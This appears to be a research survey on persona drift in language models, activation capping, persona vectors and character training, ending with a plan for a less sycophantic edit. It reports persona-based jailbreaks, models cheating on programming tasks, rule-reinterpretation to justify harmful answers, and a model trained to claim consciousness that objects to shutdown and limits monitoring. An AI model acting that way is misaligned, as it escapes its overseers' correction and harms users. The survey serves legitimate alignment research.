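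The axis measures only distance from the default Assistant persona. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so a developer can't tell from the position which character has replaced it or whether that character is consistent.

### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. Each of the three chat models had 100 conversations of each kind with each simulated user, lasting up to 15 turns. The chat models had no system prompt, and the researchers averaged the chat models' position on the axis at every turn.

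In coding conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant end throughout. They were mostly stable in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Emotional support and philosophy conversations moved all three models well away from the Assistant end, whichever model played the user. Philosophy had the largest effect on Llama.

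The team then looked at which of 15,000 user messages came before high and low positions. Models stayed near the default after requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. They moved away from it after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific authorial voice, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded to know what its experience felt like.

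The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the position depends mainly on what the user has just said. Much of the drift may be an immediate response to messages that become more personal or probing as the conversation goes on, rather than a gradual loosening. If so, changing the subject should reverse it. That happened in one conversation where a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

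Moving away from the default persona carries some risk. In another experiment, the first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. In longer case studies, Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed he was awakening its consciousness, even after he mentioned that his family was worried, and Llama endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind.

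Coding may be less safe from drift than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 frontier models from ten organisations during long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. A few did so almost at once, others only after tens of steps, and one model barely changed. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary, as coding tools do to save space, did not reliably reset the persona. The two findings are compatible, because these sessions ran to as many as 1,500 steps rather than 15 turns of conversation, and the study judged behaviour rather than activations.

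### Activation capping

The simplest way to keep a model near its default would be to add the Assistant Axis to its activations all the time, but constant steering can damage its abilities. Lu and colleagues instead intervene only when the model's position falls below a threshold, τ:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the original activation and v is the axis, scaled to length one. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 10 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The method is called activation capping, but here it sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses both kinds of limit and calls the lower one a "floor" and the upper one a "cap".

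The team chose τ by trying four percentiles of the positions of 912,000 sampled responses from the default Assistant and the other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, in the later part of each network.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that ask the model to play someone willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. But the jailbreaks had worked 65% to 88% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The researchers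 also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

There is less evidence that capping prevents drift in long conversations. It comes from a few case studies in which the team replayed conversations with capping, using the same user messages. The capped Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theory about its consciousness, and the capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress. Because the user's messages were fixed, the replays don't show how a real person would have responded to the more reserved model.

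### When a trait has been edited

All of this concerns the default persona of unedited models. A smaller group of studies has followed a deliberately changed trait over many turns.

Baines and colleagues, who trained the Big Five adapters, lowered the openness of Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: a system prompt, activation capping and a LoRA adapter. They chose openness because they guessed that it reflects a model's willingness to role-play. Over 15 turns, openness returned to the unmodified model's level with the system prompt, but stayed low throughout with capping or the adapter. The text was slightly more coherent with the adapter than with capping.

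The result is promising but preliminary. Each condition had two runs of ten conversations, and the researchers did not match the three methods on how much they lowered openness at the start. The system prompt's effect may have faded sooner partly because it was weaker to begin with. The researchers also tracked only openness, so other traits could have drifted while openness held steady.

The same team studied frustration in Gemma-3-27B, whose responses become increasingly desperate when it cannot solve a puzzle. Over eight turns of impossible problems, an adapter that lowers neuroticism reduced frustration, and one that raises neuroticism increased it. The control adapter also had some effect.

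*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows. An adapter or a steering vector acts on every new token, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to old text.

If that were the whole explanation, a steered persona should always outlast a prompted one. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested this with six occupations, including cashier and professor of corporate law. They assigned each role with a prompt, a steering vector or both, and held 18 conversations of 30 turns per condition with each of two small models. A judge scored how well each reply fitted the role, from 0 to 3.

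| Model and method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the steered role declined a little more slowly than the prompted one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Combining steering and prompting gave the strongest start and the fastest decline. On Llama, the steered role declined less, but it was weaker to begin with because the vector barely worked. With 18 conversations per condition, the study could have missed a modest advantage for steering, but it shows that steering the activations at every new token doesn't guarantee a stable persona.

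Experiments with topics and styles rather than character traits also found that steering fades, though sometimes more slowly than the effect of a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept. Over 20 turns, that share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own steering method. With a standard steering vector, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With the method in *DIAL* (2026), the concept score fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. When the user instead requested the concept only once, at the start, the score at the tenth turn was 0.14, about the same as with no request.

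Steering held up better in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026), which used system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B hide its mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Honesty lasted throughout 20 five-turn conversations, and compassion throughout 40 ten-turn ones. But steering every token equally made the model repeat itself, and in the compassion test the text became less coherent as the conversation went on. Two methods that steer a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary caused less repetition.

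The direction of the change may partly explain these differences. Honesty and compassion are already part of the Assistant persona, so steering towards them pushes the model back to its default. Lowering openness may do the same if it makes the model less inclined to role-play. A cashier persona or an unusual topic moves the model away from its default, and those changes faded. But the studies also differ in method, model size and conversation length, and direction can't be the only factor because the effect of the openness prompt faded too.

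### What this says about edited models

No study covered here follows a model through a long conversation after narrow fine-tuning has made it broadly misaligned, or after it has unlearned a disposition. Herbster and colleagues steered a misaligned copy of Llama that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Steering raised its score on the MASK honesty test from 46% to between 75% and 79%, but they did not track the model over several turns.

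The results for unedited models are still useful as a baseline. If the original Assistant becomes a devoted companion after ten turns of emotional conversation, an edited model that does the same hasn't necessarily lost anything through the edit. The results also suggest that a developer who has made a model frank should test it with distressed users and with questions about its own nature, as well as with essays and business plans.

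An edit could make the persona easier or harder to dislodge in a long conversation. A model fine-tuned to be frank instead of flattering might drift back to flattery, as a prompted model drifts back to its default, or frankness might have become part of the default it drifts away from. Its position on the Assistant Axis wouldn't distinguish these cases, because frank and flattering assistants could be equally close to the Assistant end. To tell which had happened, the developer would have to run the same conversations with the original model, a benign control and the edited model, and score frankness and several other traits at every turn.

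If the developer computed the axis and threshold before the edit, capping the edited model could pull it back towards its old character. Recomputing both after the edit is safer, although old directions sometimes still work. For example, the honesty direction that corrected the misaligned Llama came from the model before fine-tuning.

### The cost of holding a persona in place

A cap calibrated on an edited model keeps the model near its new default. If the edit has made the Assistant malicious or careless, the cap could make it behave that way more consistently.

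Even with a good default, capping may change more than Anthropic implies when it describes most behaviour as untouched. The chosen threshold is close to the Assistant's average position, so many ordinary replies must fall below it and receive a small push. Herbster and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their methods on Llama. Activations for neutral questions fell around or below the honesty boundary, so the method changed them too, and the model did worse on general benchmarks.

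Capping is most likely to impair role-play. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, and novelists have good reason to make such requests. Lu and colleagues did not test capped models on fiction or acting, though the capped Qwen still accepted the part of the insider-trading broker and steered the user towards legal alternatives.

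A model's default persona already restricts the characters it can play. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models acted out forty books and scripts. Their characters remained recognisable, but the plots moved away from the originals because a model's own tendencies limited what a character did whenever they conflicted with the role. A cap would probably tighten this limit. It is unclear from the study whether fine-tuning changes it.

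A cap based only on distance from the Assistant restrains both an angel and a demon, since they are about equally far from it. A developer could switch the cap off for fiction, but a persona-based jailbreak is also a request to play a character, so this could let jailbreaks through too.

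## Methods meant to change a disposition and keep the character whole

Activation capping holds a model near the persona it already has. A developer who wants to change one part of that persona without disturbing the rest needs another method. Researchers have tried changing the training data, the activations during training, the model's picture of itself, and pretraining.

### Screening data with persona vectors

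Training examples can strengthen a trait without openly displaying it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find such examples before training. The developer runs each example through the model and measures how strongly it activates the trait's vector. The resulting score, the projection difference, estimates how much training on that example would strengthen the trait.

The team tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned models on examples with high, low or random scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). High-scoring examples strengthened the trait more than random ones did, and low-scoring ones usually had the reverse effect. This held even after a language model removed the examples that explicitly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring examples were surprising, such as requests for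 romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

For the sycophancy edit, the developer could check whether training on a set of frank essay reviews would also make the model colder or more pessimistic. The check covers only traits the developer has built a vector for, and most persona vectors failed to separate the more damaging false-fact datasets from the less damaging ones. The check also can't show whether the trained model will be consistent.

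### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Developers sometimes need to train on data that would give the model an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. Anthropic first tried training on such data and subtracting the trait's persona vector afterwards, which reversed the change in character but made the model less capable. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already makes the model lean towards flattery, so its weights need to change less to fit flattering examples. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering limited all three unwanted traits and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Inoculation prompting relies on much the same idea but uses a prompt instead of a vector.

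*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measured how much the method interferes with learning new facts. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B a thousand facts from after its training cutoff. Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to make things up, so they used the hallucination vector to prevent this. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the vector afterwards, strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%, which is clearly better but still below what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

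The researchers also applied preventative steering while training on harmless medical answers. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, and MMLU scores barely changed. The follow-up presents this as reassuring, but the model's character still changed when nothing in the data gave a reason for it to. Both traits probably fell because the model learned to cancel the added vector and kept doing so after the vector was removed.

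A developer could use this effect to reduce sycophancy. However, a model that never praises good work could also score near zero for flattery. The follow-up measured only the three traits and MMLU, so it doesn't rule out that the model stopped giving deserved praise. It also didn't test whether the trait returns when prompts put the network in a state similar to the one the added vector produces, as happens after inoculation.

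### Training a whole character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a complete character instead of suppressing one trait. Training begins with a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave, which here consists of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant, for example, includes a statement on joking about its own imperfections.

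A larger model then answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without it. DPO trains the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers. In the last stage, the partly trained model generates 10,000 answers to reflective prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these texts.

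The researchers trained eleven characters into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. One character flatters users and excuses their mistakes. Another, called "flourishing", tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

To measure the change without relying on self-reports, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had picked, and a judge model identified the choice. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" character. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitution listed only desirable traits. The method therefore changes more than the listed traits, but the traits it changes seem to belong together.

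The next test measured whether the character persisted when the model was told to drop any role-play and answer as its true self. A classifier predicted which of the eleven characters had written each reply, and on average it performed best on the character-trained models. Characters set by system prompts often disappeared, while those produced by steering persisted fairly well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

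The researchers also had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the character in the second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Preference training only | With self-written texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

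The self-written texts helped the models stay in character after an out-of-character reply, which is evidence of consistency within a conversation, though over only two turns. Maiya and colleagues also report that a judge found the trained models more "coherent" than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, but this refers to the coherence of the text, not of the character. The classifier mostly detects manner, and a model can sound candid while contradicting itself about whether a business plan will fail.

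The paper calls the effect on general ability minimal except for a deliberately malicious character. Yet Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character. That is worrying for an assistant meant to tell hard truths, though Llama's score fell by only 3 points and Gemma's hardly changed.

Training on self-descriptions also makes the edit harder for a developer to audit. If the model has been trained to describe itself as candid, its claim to be candid is weaker evidence that it behaves candidly.

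### Strengthening self-recognition

Another approach is to strengthen the model's identity before an edit that might damage it. In March 2026, *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* proposed doing this by training the model on 2,000 comparisons to tell its own news summaries from Claude's. Qwen 2.5 32B had fallen to about chance on this task after harmful training. The post reported that self-recognition training could both prevent and reverse emergent misalignment. Training on the same format with a different task, picking the longer summary, had little effect in two of the three models. It was not a proper control for the third, GPT-4.1, because its own summaries were consistently longer than Claude's.

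Commenters questioned the post's reliance on TruthfulQA, which mixes what a model knows with what it is inclined to say. The full paper, by Tagade and colleagues, added Betley's open questions and two simulated tasks in which a model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. It also weakened the claim about reversing misalignment. In GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular tastes in art, self-recognition training cut average misalignment from 0.49 to near the original 0.03, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge. In Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four kinds of training.

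The evidence for prevention is better. When GPT-4.1 received the harmless training first, only self-recognition training improved all four measures. In Qwen, training first on correct financial or medical advice worsened the later damage from risky financial advice. Self-recognition training did no substantial harm in any combination, although correct medical advice protected Seed-OSS-36B, another open model, better against risky financial advice. Training on the self-recognition comparisons with random labels increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, and OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions trained this way.

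Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens the aligned character. The March post gives a reason to doubt this, because self-recognition training protected GPT-4.1 and Qwen less well when its system prompt matched the one used in the harmful training. The post suggests that a separate prompt creates a decoy identity that absorbs some of the harm, in which case part of the protection may come from dividing the character. One commenter compared this to inoculation and warned that good traits could end up in the decoy too.

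The team had more success mixing a model's statements about itself into the harmful data. In GPT-4.1, this reduced misalignment more than ordinary instructions or an inoculation prompt, and combining it with the inoculation prompt worked best. The model still learned the unpopular tastes but showed negligible misalignment, which is close to what a selective edit should do. The method worked much less well for insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's description of itself mostly intact.

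### Building the persona in from the start

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a method from Minder and colleagues, builds the assistant's character during pretraining instead of attaching it to a finished model. The researchers wrote a constitution and had a language model add short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of the constitution, and a special marker shows that the assistant is speaking. The reflections average 53 tokens and add only about half a percent to the training text. Post-training then uses conversations written in the same voice so that the chat assistant takes on the persona from pretraining, a step the researchers call persona binding.

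One experiment compared three-billion-parameter models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining, only near its end, or never. All had the same post-training. The models that saw them throughout scored best on a test of the constitution. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, these models put truthfulness and justice first, while the others favoured learning and creativity. They also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models that saw the reflections late. In smaller models, the gap was only about 4 points.

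The researchers tested binding by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of their usual rate on average. Models without reflections never cited them, so the persona from pretraining had carried over into chat.

But it did not carry over equally well for all behaviour. Changing the marker that introduces the assistant's turn left the models' values nearly intact but eliminated their resistance to jailbreaks. The character was therefore still inconsistent between contexts, because its refusals depended on one format.

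Further training also weakened the character. After 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples returned the rate to about 2% and restored most of the lost value alignment.

Early training may not protect a model from harmful edits. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, just as other models did. That text described AI systems without giving the model a first-person persona, so the result may not apply to Minder and colleagues' method. Developers with a finished model cannot redo pretraining, so the part of this work they can use is the replay of old safety data.

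### Rules with reasons

AI companies increasingly write down the character they want their models to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word description of the model's values and character. Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and published the current version in January 2026. According to Anthropic's announcement, this version explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous one listed separate principles, and it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. It said it did this because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and that it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

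In these documents, the companies state what they want and why they expect explanations to help. The documents aren't evidence that explanations do help, but several experiments have tested this.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a stated reason can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the other's to loyalty to America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper art and fashion, and the second became more pro-American in politics. For the sycophancy edit, this suggests that stating a reason could help the model learn candour rather than pessimism from blunt reviews.

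The same team compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that gave the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed rules. They measured how often models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%, respectively. Giving reasons worked better, but adding detailed rules also helped a good deal.

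*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in 22% of test scenarios where doing so would have served its goals. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Training on a tenth as much text, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

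The explanations may not account for all of the improvement. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, which could have improved the answers in many ways. Without that step, misalignment was 19%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that behaviour transferred better when the training included reasons, but it tested this in small models that learned habits such as putting final answers in a box.

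The strongest counter-evidence comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026). In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The models learned to give the matching reason when asked, but otherwise behaved much alike.

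The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, which broke a rule. After 60 steps, the character-trained models answered 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the model without character training. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared, regardless of the reasons included in the constitution.

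This experiment had only one character-training run per constitution, and the reasons given for the rules were odd. America's lead in AI, for example, is a poor reason not to help a criminal. Better reasons might have had more effect. Still, the experiment shows that adding some justification to a list of rules isn't enough.

It also taught the character-trained models to argue around their rules rather than abandon them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The figure was 34% for the model without character training. More of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. After separate training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the other model on a set of mostly written tasks.

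### A firm identity and later correction

A method that makes a character hard to dislodge could also make a mistake in that character hard to fix. The clearest warning comes from *Consciousness Cluster*, in which Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. The training answers didn't mention shutdown, monitoring or retraining, but the model came to object to shutdown, monitoring and changes to its persona. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring.

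The model did this openly and stayed helpful, even with tasks it said it disliked. Chua and colleagues saw no sabotage. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same direction, but less. The controls were models trained to say they were not conscious or that they ran on a toaster. The toaster model showed no significant change.

One commenter argued that the preferences were not really new and that the training had changed only the model's belief about whether it was conscious. He asked an unmodified GPT-4.1 to rate how good or bad various treatments would be for a conscious AI. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the changes that Chua and colleagues had found, and it gave its lowest rating, −5, to changing such an AI's core values without its input. The commenter called this a low-effort test, with one prompt and one answer, but his explanation is plausible. Chua and colleagues agreed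 that most of the preferences were predictable but replied that the differences between models still needed explaining.

Others suspected that the model was role-playing, or thought that training on text unlike the model's own writing had exaggerated the effect. Chua and colleagues tested the second explanation by training on answers the model had written itself, and the effect became stronger. They think this is because those answers discuss consciousness at greater length. Another commenter pointed out that DeepSeek hardly changed in most of the longer behavioural tests.

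If the first commenter is right, the model objects to being edited because it is coherent. The original GPT-4.1 held that nobody should alter a conscious AI's values without consulting it, and also that it was not conscious. Once training had reversed the second belief, objecting to edits followed from the first. A developer therefore can't assume that a more coherent model will be easier to correct.

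One method is to make acceptance of correction part of the character. Anthropic says its constitution generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach by training models on documents that explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After further training on ordinary conversations, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful action when it faced replacement in 5% of cases, down from 68%, and Qwen3-32B did so in 7%, down from 54%.

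These figures show that a model with explicit principles can accept being replaced, at least in simulations, but not that such a model would be easy to retrain. It also seems possible to strengthen a model's identity without giving it a stake in its own survival. Weckauff and colleagues found that training misaligned models to deny being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much as training them to claim to be conscious.

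### A plan for the sycophancy edit

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model could start with a short constitution that describes the new disposition and gives reasons for it. The developer might write that the assistant tells people when their plan is likely to fail, because they are about to risk their money on its advice, and that it praises good work for the same reason.

Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter is probably the best method. Steering pushes every reply in the same direction, and most unlearning objectives don't specify what should replace the flattery. The original model can write the training answers with the constitution in its prompt, revise them against the constitution, and then be fine-tuned on them without that prompt. Training on its own answers should give the model less to associate with particular cues. As in PACT, the answers should acknowledge pressure from the user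 before giving a verdict.

The prompts should cover essays, business plans, code, health and factual disputes, with varied system prompts and some long conversations. About half the work users submit should be good, and many users should be right. Otherwise, a pessimist or a contrarian would fit the data as well as a candid adviser. Before training, the developer can use persona vectors to screen the answers for sycophancy, coldness and pessimism.

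The retain data should be the original model's good responses in situations where the edit might make it respond worse, such as comforting someone who is grieving, keeping a secret, playing a role, following formatting rules and accepting a valid correction. Including a small share of the original safety examples, perhaps 5%, should guard against the model losing its refusals.

The developer should also train a benign control on the same prompts, using the original model's ordinary answers but excluding flattering ones, and save checkpoints of both models often. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned an average of 93% of an insecure-code task before broad misalignment appeared, so an earlier checkpoint may be nearly as frank and have fewer side effects. In one run, however, avoiding misalignment meant stopping when the model had learned only 75% of the task.

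The original model, the control and the edited model should all take the following tests.

| Kind of coherence | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description with conduct | Ask how many of 100 users with a hopeless plan it would discourage, then count how many it does | The estimate and the count change by very different amounts |
| One answer with its repetition | Present one ruinous plan in 20 new conversations and group the verdicts | More conflicting verdicts than the original model gives |
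| One context with another | Have a student, a professor and a distressed friend make the same false claim, in several formats | The facts change with the speaker or format |
| Early with late | Let a user plead for the same plan over 30 turns, then supply a signed contract | The verdict softens before the contract, or ignores it |
| Values and beliefs with each other | Ask whether a good assistant ever discourages people, then present a case where honesty would | The stated principle and the verdict conflict |

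The self-description check should include questions about what "you" would do and questions that refer to the model by name. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked about its own beliefs than when asked about Claude's.

The test cases should not resemble the training examples too closely, apart from a few used to look for cues. When the same team trained Claude on scenarios much like those in their test, its score improved, but its results in a broader audit of its behaviour did not.

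If the control also fails a check, the training procedure is the likely cause, and the developer could try a lower learning rate or an earlier version. If only the edited model fails, the training answers need improving. For example, a model that gives way late in a conversation needs more long conversations in its data. The self-written texts from *Open Character Training* might also help, but the developer should add them last, because after that the model's description of itself will partly be a product of training on those texts.
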